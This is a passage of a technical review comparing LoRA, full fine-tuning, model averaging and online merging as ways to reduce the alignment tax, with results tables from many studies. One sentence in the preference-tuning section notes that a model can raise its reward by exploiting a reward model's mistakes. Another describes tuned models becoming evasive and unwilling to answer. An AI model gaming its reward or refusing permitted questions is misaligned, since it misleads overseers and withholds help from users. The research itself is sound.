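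In code instruction tuning, LoRA scored 18.5 points higher on old abilities than full fine-tuning at the same HumanEval score. Stopping full fine-tuning early would not have closed the gap, because its score on old abilities had already fallen to 0.595 after one epoch. But in continued pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on both GSM8K and old abilities with a quarter of the data. With all 20 billion tokens, it reached 0.293 on GSM8K and still scored 0.618 on old abilities.

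Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. For mathematics instruction tuning, though, the results barely separate the two methods. The 1.6-point difference on GSM8K is within sampling error for a test of 1,319 questions. Earlier in training, LoRA is even slightly ahead. After two epochs it had learned as much as full fine-tuning had after one (0.607 against 0.604) and retained slightly more (0.607 against 0.598).

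They suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. If so, LoRA helps most when the new data would otherwise cause the most forgetting.

They also tested two older ways of restraining training that leave every weight trainable. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout randomly disables some connections between words during training. On the programming questions, models trained with either method forgot roughly as much as those trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, while LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot far less. So not every restraint on training provides LoRA's benefit.

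### A general instruction dataset

Tülu-v2-mix was the closest dataset to alignment data that Biderman and colleagues used. Its roughly 326,000 examples include conversations, step-by-step reasoning, science and code, and train a model to act as a general assistant. Biderman and colleagues did not test refusals, but they scored conversation with MT-Bench, on which the model gets 2.74 out of 10 before fine-tuning.

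| Method | MT-Bench after 2, 4 and 6 epochs | Old abilities after 2, 4 and 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 5.83, 5.84, 5.86 | 0.660, 0.652, 0.621 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.79, 5.83, 5.89 | 0.653, 0.649, 0.629 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.68, 6.00, 5.71 | 0.650, 0.657, 0.657 |

The MT-Bench scores are too close to separate the methods, since the test has only 80 questions. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had the best score on old abilities. Another four epochs barely improved its conversational ability and lowered its score on old abilities by 3.9 points, while the score for LoRA at rank 16 did not fall. Here LoRA protected the model only against training for too long, and stopping full fine-tuning after two epochs would also have avoided the tax.

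LoRA at rank 16 also learned less of the mathematics in the training mix. Its best GSM8K score was 0.280, compared with 0.324 for full fine-tuning after two epochs and 0.335 for LoRA at rank 256 after four.

### The choice of learning rate

Across these three instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA's advantage is larger when Biderman and colleagues used a higher learning rate for full fine-tuning. The table shows scores on old abilities after two epochs, with LoRA at rank 256.

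| Instruction data | Learning rate, full | Learning rate, LoRA | Old abilities, full | Old abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.579 | 0.659 |
| Mathematics | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.599 | 0.607 |
| Tülu-v2-mix | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 0.660 | 0.653 |

The three datasets differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish that the learning rate is responsible. It is a plausible cause, though, because each rate was chosen only for how well the model learned, not for how much it forgot. On the programming questions, two other rates brought full fine-tuning to within 10% of its best HumanEval score, but the trade-off curves include only the best rate. One of the omitted rates might have given a better balance between learning and forgetting.

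Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, drew the curves using every learning rate they tried and checkpoints throughout each run. They pretrained GPT-2-small, a much smaller model, and fine-tuned it separately on mathematics, programming and Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They measured learning by loss on new examples of the task, and forgetting by loss on pretraining text.

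For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave better trade-offs than lower ones, the opposite of what we would expect if extra capacity caused the forgetting. Full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when they trained Llama-2-7B on the mathematics problems that Biderman and colleagues had used. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for learning, they reproduced the earlier result that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

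This is the strongest evidence that LoRA forgets less because it learns less, and that its tradeoff between learning and forgetting is no better than full fine-tuning's, and possibly worse. But Liu and colleagues did not train the 7-billion-parameter model on code, where LoRA had its largest lead. Their programming result comes only from GPT-2-small, so whether a lower learning rate would remove the 18.5-point gap is unknown.

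The learning rate also affects forgetting when models are trained on alignment data. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about one billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about being helpful and harmless. Among models that fitted this data equally well, those trained with higher learning rates had lost more general ability. Using a small learning rate is therefore another way to reduce forgetting, which the section on output drift discusses.

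Fair comparisons of fine-tuning methods are rare. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that introduced methods like LoRA. Only seven clearly documented trying at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main baseline, and choosing among them on separate validation data.

### Newer models and customer tasks

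On more recent models, LoRA has little advantage over full fine-tuning, even when each method's learning rate is tuned separately. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on four tasks from Baseten customers. The best learning rate for LoRA was typically about 33 times the best for full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, in line with the near-equal losses Thinking Machines Lab had found.

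This experiment reverses the usual roles because the new task is domain training and the ability at risk is part of alignment. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on customer-support data and measured forgetting with IFEval, a test of instruction following. The model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight.

When they compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same model, task and number of epochs, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the customer's task, and neither method scored consistently higher on IFEval. They conclude that longer training causes the decline in instruction following with either method. However, they chose learning rates by loss on the customer's task and did not trace complete trade-off curves, so a lower learning rate might have helped either method.

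Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, made more difference than restricting the rank. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the usual optimizer, AdamW, and with a newer one, Muon. The models did about equally well on the customers' tasks, but those trained with Muon scored higher on IFEval for all four datasets, by an average of 0.09. The study tested only one checkpoint for each combination of optimizer and dataset. Even so, this is another case where forgetting changed at similar task performance while every weight stayed trainable.

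Liu and colleagues also compared these two optimizers. With GPT-2-small, the model always forgot least for what it learned when they fine-tuned it with the optimizer that had pretrained it. Their explanation begins with an approximation of the damage that an update ΔW does in one layer:

damage ≈ ½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the input that the layer receives when the model reads pretraining text, and E is the average over such inputs. Rank does not appear in this formula, only how strongly the update acts on the inputs that old tasks produce.

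They argue that each optimizer leaves its own pattern in these inputs. AdamW, for example, tends to produce inputs with a few large entries and many small ones. Using the same optimizer again gives updates that fit the pattern, but LoRA's two-matrix form does not allow these updates. The argument depends on strong simplifying assumptions about the inputs, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

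### Does full fine-tuning use more directions than it needs?

Even if the trade-off curves are similar, full fine-tuning might still make unnecessary changes. Biderman and colleagues looked for them by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and counting how many directions were needed to account for 90% of the variance in the difference. After only 0.25 billion tokens of continued pretraining on code, the count was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it rose with further training.

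Some of the extra directions may have been necessary, because in continued pretraining on code, LoRA never learned as much as full fine-tuning, even at rank 256. Biderman and colleagues did not count these directions for instruction tuning, where rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning. They also point out that full fine-tuning may typically find high-rank solutions even when low-rank ones exist.

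In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of a surplus. They trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, not on alignment or the kind of domain training described above. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, rank-1 LoRA reached 86.8% accuracy and full fine-tuning 87.5%. Yet the updates from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400. Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix uses from how evenly its singular values are spread, so full fine-tuning used hundreds of directions per matrix when one was enough for nearly the same accuracy.

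LoRA also forgot less on all six tasks, as measured by how well the model still predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. On four of the tasks, every LoRA rank came within about 1.1 points of full fine-tuning's accuracy, so less learning alone does not explain the reduced forgetting on those tasks. This matches the hypothesis, because full fine-tuning, which has surplus directions, did more damage at nearly equal learning. But Shuttleworth and colleagues used a single learning rate for full fine-tuning, and their LoRA experiments show how much the learning rate can matter.

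### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different marks on a weight matrix. The difference lies in the matrix's singular vectors, the perpendicular directions into which the singular value decomposition separates it. After full fine-tuning, the strongest singular vectors closely resemble those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest are nearly perpendicular to all the original ones. They call these intruder dimensions, and find them as follows:

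1. Compute the singular vectors of the original matrix, x₁, x₂ and so on, and those of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take each of the ten strongest singular vectors y of the fine-tuned matrix and calculate its cosine similarity with every xᵢ, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.
3. Count y as an intruder if the largest of these similarities is below a chosen threshold ε.

In a high-dimensional space, a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every direction in a complete set of perpendicular directions. A vector spread evenly over the set has a similarity of 0.71 with each direction in two dimensions, but only 1/√4096, about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A low-rank update concentrated in such a direction becomes one of the strongest parts of the matrix once it is large enough.

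The Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained with LoRA contained intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, a LoRA model trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned one. The fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest singular vectors. Restricting the rank therefore seems to create intruder dimensions.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and changed its size after training:

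W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the update, u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its singular value. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. In the table, forgetting is how much fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining text, and both columns give relative changes.

| Model and training data | LoRA rank | λ | Change in new-task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
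|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, programming | 256 | 0.3 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| RoBERTa-base, question matching (QQP) | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |

In the first and last rows, shrinking the intruders removed a third of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning. As a control in the RoBERTa models, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring singular vector from the original matrix, and forgetting rose. Enlarging the intruders also increased forgetting, so they seem to cause some of LoRA's forgetting.

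But the intruders cannot explain why full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting, since it produces almost none of them. Full fine-tuning must damage old abilities in some other way, perhaps through many small changes to existing directions. The second and third rows also show that the intruders sometimes encode part of what the model has learned.

### When LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning

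The number of intruders depends heavily on α, because LoRA scales its update by α/r, where r is the rank. Setting α to twice the rank gives a factor of 2 at every rank. If α stays at 8, the factor falls to 0.125 at rank 64. Shuttleworth and colleagues tried both rules with RoBERTa-base and reached similar accuracy on the new tasks. With α fixed at 8, the high-rank models had more intruders and forgot more of the pretraining text.

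With α = 8, the updates also had a much lower effective rank. At rank 768, it was mostly below 50, compared with above 100 for α = 2r. The α = 8 update caused more forgetting even though it acted in fewer directions and both models had the same number of trainable parameters. If surplus directions were the main cause of forgetting, the α = 2r update should have caused more.

The learning rate had a similar effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA at rank 8 on MNLI with a range of learning rates, and the models reached similar accuracy after five epochs. Higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 across these runs, compared with 0.59 in the Llama-2-7B models.

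LoRA also did worse when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, with each finished adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. At every rank, the model lost performance on earlier tasks faster than with full fine-tuning, and it lost it fastest at the lowest ranks. Each adapter added its own intruder dimensions, which accumulated in the weights. Alignment often proceeds in stages too, so a developer who trains and merges a new adapter at each stage could have the same problem.

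*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for a similar model, with LoRA forgetting less from one task to the next. But the fully fine-tuned model ended with higher average accuracy across all the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%, despite forgetting more. LoRA must therefore have learned less, so the result doesn't show whether it forgets less at equal learning.

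### Adding a penalty to LoRA

A low rank does not by itself prevent forgetting, so some researchers have tried to protect old abilities within LoRA. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed a method called LaLoRA, which discourages changes to the adapter values that matter most to old tasks. Before training, they run a small amount of general data through the model and estimate how sensitive its predictions are to each adapter value. During training they add a penalty to the loss:

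penalty = λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is an adapter value, θᵢ⁰ is its starting point, Fᵢ is its estimated sensitivity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Values with a low Fᵢ can change freely, while those with a high Fᵢ stay close to where they started.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured old abilities with the same three benchmarks as Biderman and colleagues. For comparison, they tested a plain penalty that treats every adapter value as equally important. They report results for each penalty at two strengths, one chosen to protect old abilities and one to prioritize learning.

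| Method | Old abilities | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set to protect | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, set to learn | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Plain penalty, set to protect | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Plain penalty, set to learn | 63.3% | 24.8% |

LaLoRA kept 4.0 points more old ability than ordinary LoRA, with a drop in GSM8K score too small to distinguish from chance. At the milder settings, the plain penalty did almost as well as LaLoRA. The sensitivity estimates helped mainly at the stronger setting, where the plain penalty reduced learning by 6.4 points.

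The general data came from the same three benchmarks that measured forgetting, which may make LaLoRA look better than it is. In a further test, however, estimates from WinoGrande alone or ARC-Challenge alone reduced forgetting on all three. Sliwa and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether LoRA with a penalty would beat full fine-tuning with one.

All five rows have the same rank and number of trainable values, yet scores on old abilities differ by up to 4.8 points. Li, Lu and Liu also found that forgetting varied among methods with about the same number of trainable values. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and programming with six methods, including LoRA, each with its own learning rate. LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. PiSSA, a variant that starts training from the strongest singular directions of the original matrix,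 often caused more forgetting.

After training on mathematics, they then separately undid each update's changes to the strongest, middle and weakest singular directions of the original matrix. With all six methods, restoring the strongest directions reduced forgetting the most on average, sometimes even when it was a smaller edit than restoring the others. The changes that improved mathematics were in the strongest directions for PiSSA, but for the other methods their location varied with the model and adapter size.

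## Preference tuning: capability kept and reward lost

Most comparisons so far used supervised fine-tuning. In InstructGPT, most of the largest losses came at the next stage, preference tuning. Restricting that stage can protect old abilities, but in the most direct test it also lowered the reward. Training every weight and then undoing part of the change gave a better trade-off than LoRA.

### Reward and tax rise together

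Lin and colleagues ran that test on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining text is public. They tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and then trained it on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simple form of RLHF that works in rounds:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
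2. A reward model scores the answers, and the researchers keep the best one for each prompt.
3. They fine-tune the model on the answers they kept, and the next round starts from the result.

They ran ten rounds and compared the model with its state before the first round. The tests covered reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and four sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and science.

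The plots show the reward rising from about 5 to almost 7. Translation suffered most, with scores ranging from about 30 BLEU down to 5. Reading comprehension also kept falling, within a range of about 17 to 11. Multiple-choice accuracy rose and then fell, but it moved by only about one percentage point, so testing only multiple-choice questions would have revealed almost no alignment tax.

A model can raise its reward by giving better answers or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, so a lower reward does not always mean the model is less aligned.

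### LoRA, early stopping and penalties

Lin and colleagues then compared several ways of reducing the tax. They collected the best answers from a full run and fine-tuned the starting model on them again, each time with a different restraint:

- LoRA limited the rank of the update.
- Weight penalties subtracted λ‖θ − θ₀‖ from the reward, where θ₀ is the starting weights, so that large changes had to earn their cost.
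- Distillation penalised changes in the model's output probabilities.

For early stopping, they took the models saved after two, four, six and eight rounds of the original run.

All of these methods reduced both the alignment tax and the reward. LoRA's lower tax is therefore not enough to show that excess fine-tuning capacity causes the tax, since training for less time had the same two effects.

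Some of LoRA's lost reward may come from a learning rate that was too low, which would have made it learn less. Lin and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA does best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate.

The choice of layers also mattered more than the number of trained values. Lin and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 512 with LoRA on only the MLP layers, and only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward. When they added the attention layers, rank 16 was enough. Assuming the adapters covered every matrix in those layers, the rank-16 setup trained about 25 million values and the rank-512 setup about 470 million. This result conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that adding the attention layers brings no benefit, and Lin and colleagues do not explain why those layers mattered.

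LoRA may even reach a higher reward than full fine-tuning under proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues found full fine-tuning with PPO unstable. With a weak KL penalty, the model would suddenly refuse to answer or write broken sentences before it had reached the highest possible reward. They note that LoRA may do better because it can train without collapsing. If so, restriction would help the model learn the new behaviour, regardless of its effect on old abilities.

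### Averaging the weights before and after training

The best trade-off came from model averaging, which combines the weights from before RLHF (θ₀) with those from after it (θ):

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀)

The second form shows that averaging multiplies the whole update by α, so the model keeps all of the update at α = 1 and none at α = 0. A smaller α shrinks the update but does not change its rank, and it is applied after training has already been free to change every weight.

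In nearly all settings, the averaged models kept more capability at a given reward than models trained with the other methods. Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with mixing in pretraining text, which had recovered most of InstructGPT's losses. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Mixing in text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and the multiple-choice questions. They suggest that even this much text covered too little of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining to protect every ability.

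A simple calculation shows why shrinking an update can remove most of the damage to old tasks and keep most of the gain in reward. Suppose θ₀ is the best point for the old tasks, θ is the best point for reward, and performance on each falls with the square of the distance from its best point. Keeping a share α of the update then leaves α² of the damage and 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain in reward.

| Share of the update kept | Damage to old tasks | Gain in reward |
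|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |

Removing the last fifth of the update avoids more than a third of the damage and gives up only 4% of the gain. This holds whether the update acts in one direction or in thousands, so averaging can work without surplus directions. Its success does not rule them out, because averaging shrinks any surplus changes along with the useful ones. It does show that developers can lower the alignment tax without limiting the trainable degrees of freedom.

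Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this would keep only a fifth of the update. But in their plots, α from 0.1 to 0.6 gives rewards near the top of the range. This fits the opposite reading, in which α is the starting model's share of the mixture, so α = 0.2 would correspond to the 80% row in the table.

Their own explanation for the success of averaging is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text. In their theory, each model uses n features, the two share n_o of them, and each feature can fail with the same probability. If the tasks are similar, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

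2n² / (n + n_o)

features. With 20 features each and 5 in common, averaging is worth 32 features. If the models share all 20, it adds nothing. It also adds nothing when the two tasks are unrelated, because features that help with one are no use for the other. The theorem concerns simple classifiers, so for a language model it is only a guide to what might happen.

### Averaging layer by layer

The theory predicts that averaging helps most in the early layers, which process basic properties of words that both old and new tasks need. To test this, Lin and colleagues split the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both reward and reading comprehension, and it helped in the same way after DPO and PPO.

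Partly undoing full fine-tuning's changes to the early layers improved both old abilities and reward. This is some of the best evidence in the study for harmful surplus changes, which lower old abilities without helping the reward. But the changes may have been useful, and mixing them with the original weights better still, as the feature theory suggests. Freezing the early layers during training would help to separate these explanations.

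Lin and colleagues next let each group have its own value of α, while keeping the average of the three fixed. They generated answers with the RLHF model, kept about 2,000 with high rewards, and chose the values of α that made those answers most probable. This method, heterogeneous model averaging, gave a better trade-off than using one α for the whole model.

Lin and colleagues also tried dividing the layers into six and nine groups. At the same average α, more groups raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, and the trade-off was slightly worse than with three groups, which they attribute to overfitting. This is a small but direct example of extra adjustable values increasing the tax, although nine groups still did better than plain averaging.

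The method was checked on two larger models that other developers had already aligned. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma builds on Google's Gemma-7B. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β, as released | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged by layer | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, as released | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged by layer |
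|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Multiple choice | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved, but some gains are tiny. The larger rise in win rate, 1.2 points, amounts to about ten of the test's 805 questions and could be due to chance. Still, averaging recovered some capability in both models with no sign of lost alignment.

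### Merging at every training step

Averaging after training can only choose a point between two finished models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, moved the merging into the training itself. If Δθ is the change that an ordinary optimizer would make at one step, their optimizer makes this change instead:

(1 − α)F(Δθ) + αF(τ)

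Here τ is the difference between the model after SFT and the pretrained model, so each step also moves a little in the direction of SFT. F keeps a random selection of the entries and sets the rest to zero. In one experiment, training remained stable when F discarded 99.95% of the entries. The final update need not be sparse, because the random selection changes at every step.

Lu and colleagues trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 ranked. They measured capability on 12 benchmarks, and alignment with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers. The table gives their results for the two larger models. The last row for each model shows the results with the OnDARE optimizer, the version of online merging described above.

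| Model | Training | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| | LoRA | 58.6 | 7.04 | 11.33 |
| | Averaging after training | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.01 |
| | Online merging | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
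| | LoRA | 58.6 | 8.11 | 23.94 |
| | Averaging after training | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.12 |
| | Online merging | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.67 |

Full fine-tuning did not lower the average score in either model, so there was no overall tax for LoRA to remove. Some individual scores did fall, such as Qwen's coding score, which went from 23.0 to 22.1. LoRA's scores differed only slightly from those of full fine-tuning, and most of its lead on Llama's benchmarks came from one category, agent tasks. On AlpacaEval, LoRA scored slightly lower than full fine-tuning in both models and in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

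Plain averaging did much worse here than in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. In Qwen it lost all of the gain on AlpacaEval, and in Llama it left the benchmark average below its level before DPO. More than half of Llama's drop relative to full fine-tuning came from one category, which tests whether the model switches languages unexpectedly. Averaging may not be worthwhile when full fine-tuning has done little damage.

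Online merging, which left every weight trainable, had the best benchmark average and MT-Bench score for both models, but it did not remove the trade-off. In separate runs on the 1.8-billion-parameter model, Lu and colleagues gradually weakened the pull towards the SFT direction. Between the setting with the best benchmark average and the one with the weakest pull, MT-Bench rose from 4.66 to 4.85 and the benchmark average fell from 41.8 to 39.2.

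They also varied how often they merged, from every 5 steps to every 200. Less frequent merging clearly lowered MT-Bench scores but had less effect on the benchmarks. Merging during training therefore seems to help mainly by raising the reward, and less by preventing forgetting.

### PPO at rank 8

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) make the clearest case for LoRA in reinforcement learning in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, applying LoRA at rank 8 to the attention layers only. They compared the result with a fully fine-tuned model released by AlpacaFarm, which was trained from the same SFT model with the same reward model.

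They measured alignment by how often a group of judge models preferred each model's answers over those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. To measure capability, they asked each model to write short biographies of 183 people and calculated the percentage of stated facts that were correct.

| Model | Win rate | Correct facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, before PPO | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
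| PPO, full fine-tuning | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| PPO, LoRA, same KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| PPO, LoRA, no KL penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

With the same KL penalty, LoRA achieved a slightly higher win rate than full fine-tuning and lost 0.3 points of factual accuracy, while full fine-tuning lost 5.2. Part of this difference could arise because the LoRA model made fewer claims and may have left out the doubtful ones. But without the penalty, LoRA made almost as many claims as full fine-tuning and was still 3.9 points more accurate. The averages without the penalty imply that both models made about 13 correct claims per biography, while the LoRA model made about 21 false ones and the fully fine-tuned model about 24.

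This looks like a lower tax at equal alignment, but Sun, Gupta and Iyyer did not run the full fine-tuning themselves. The released model they used for comparison had trained for the equivalent of 40 steps and theirs for 100, and other settings may have differed. They also tested only one kind of capability.

They propose that LoRA itself acts as a restraint, since removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate. But full fine-tuning without the penalty might have done equally well, and they lacked the computing power to test it. LoRA also did not stop the model's outputs from changing. After 180 steps without the penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model was about six times as large as with a standard penalty. A later section covers whether that drift predicts forgetting better than rank does.

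### DPO with low-rank adapters

A low rank does not guarantee a low tax in DPO. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 300 experiments on seven-billion-parameter models. The experiments used LoRA and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights with less precision.

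The table below shows results for DPO with rank-16 QLoRA on two harmlessness preference datasets. BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 difficult tasks. The last column gives a classifier's score for the model's answers to prompts likely to provoke toxic ones, where higher is better.

| Model | Preference data | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 59.0 | 39.5 | 1.26 |
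| | HH-RLHF | 48.4 | 14.9 | 3.20 |
| | BeaverTails | 59.0 | 40.2 | −3.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 53.5 | 38.5 | 1.27 |
| | HH-RLHF | 52.7 | 37.8 | 2.66 |
| | BeaverTails | 52.9 | 39.2 | 3.52 |

After tuning on HH-RLHF, the pretrained Mistral-7B lost 10.6 points on MMLU and 24.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, despite the rank limit. After tuning on BeaverTails, it kept its performance on both benchmarks but became more toxic. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 0.8 points on either benchmark and became less toxic with both datasets. At the same rank, the size of the tax therefore depended heavily on the starting model and the data.

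For the instruction-tuned model, BeaverTails gave better results than HH-RLHF on all three tests. Thakkar and colleagues point out that many of the preferred answers in HH-RLHF avoid the question, while those in BeaverTails are more informative. Training on evasive answers could lower benchmark scores by making a model less willing to answer.

The number of trained values also fails to explain why DPO preserved capability better than SFT. On the same BeaverTails preferences, SFT lowered the instruction-tuned model's MMLU score by 1.7 points and its BIG-Bench Hard score by 1.9. DPO lowered MMLU by 0.6 and raised BIG-Bench Hard by 0.7, and it also made the model less toxic. Yet DPO trained more values, about 42 million compared with 27 million, because its adapters covered more of the model's matrices. DPO used a quarter of SFT's learning rate, which may account for some of its advantage.

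Thakkar and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning, so their results cannot show whether it would have lost more. In the earlier experiments, Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under DPO, on safety data, and found no clear advantage for LoRA.

It is also unclear how rank affects the trade-off. Thakkar and colleagues tried ranks 8, 16 and 32 for DPO but reported results only for the one that did best on held-out preference data. Lin and colleagues listed the ranks that reached a reasonable reward but did not report the tax at each, and Sun, Gupta and Iyyer used rank 8 throughout. A useful experiment would plot capability against reward for each rank, with the learning rate tuned each time. It would also need newer and larger models, since these studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with at most eight billion parameters.

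## Sparse updates and frozen layers

Developers can also restrict fine-tuning by freezing individual weights or whole layers. This limits where the model changes, whereas LoRA limits the directions in which an update can act. If the alignment tax comes from giving fine-tuning more freedom than it needs, freezing should lower it too. Freezing also helps separate the effect of how many weights are trained from the effect of where they are in the model.

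### Few weights, many directions

For an n × n matrix, the diagonal update from the first section has an opposite, which changes every entry but has rank 1.

| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Share of entries changed at n = 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each diagonal entry | n | n | 0.02% |
| Add 1 to every entry | n² | 1 | 100% |

The diagonal update changes the output for every nonzero input. The second update depends only on the sum of the input's entries, so it has no effect on inputs whose entries sum to zero.

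The guarantee that Xue and Mirzasoleiman derived for LoRA depends on rank, so it doesn't cover a sparse update of full rank, even if few weights change. If such an update did protect old abilities, it would have to do so for another reason.

### Most weights stay the same in preference tuning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after preference tuning or other RL, covering seven algorithms, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. Training could change every weight, but 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT.

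A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. An appendix repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller, which changes the count a lot for some models.

| Model | Training | Unchanged, usual tolerance | Unchanged, strict tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, a relative of DPO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
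| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Even on the strict count, at least half of the weights stayed the same in every model listed. But the updates were nearly full rank in the four models whose rank Mukherjee and colleagues report, averaging more than 99% of the maximum. The changes were also spread almost evenly over the layers, so freezing whole layers would not reproduce the pattern.

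The type of data affected how many weights changed more than the choice between SFT and RL did. SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each step) made almost no difference.

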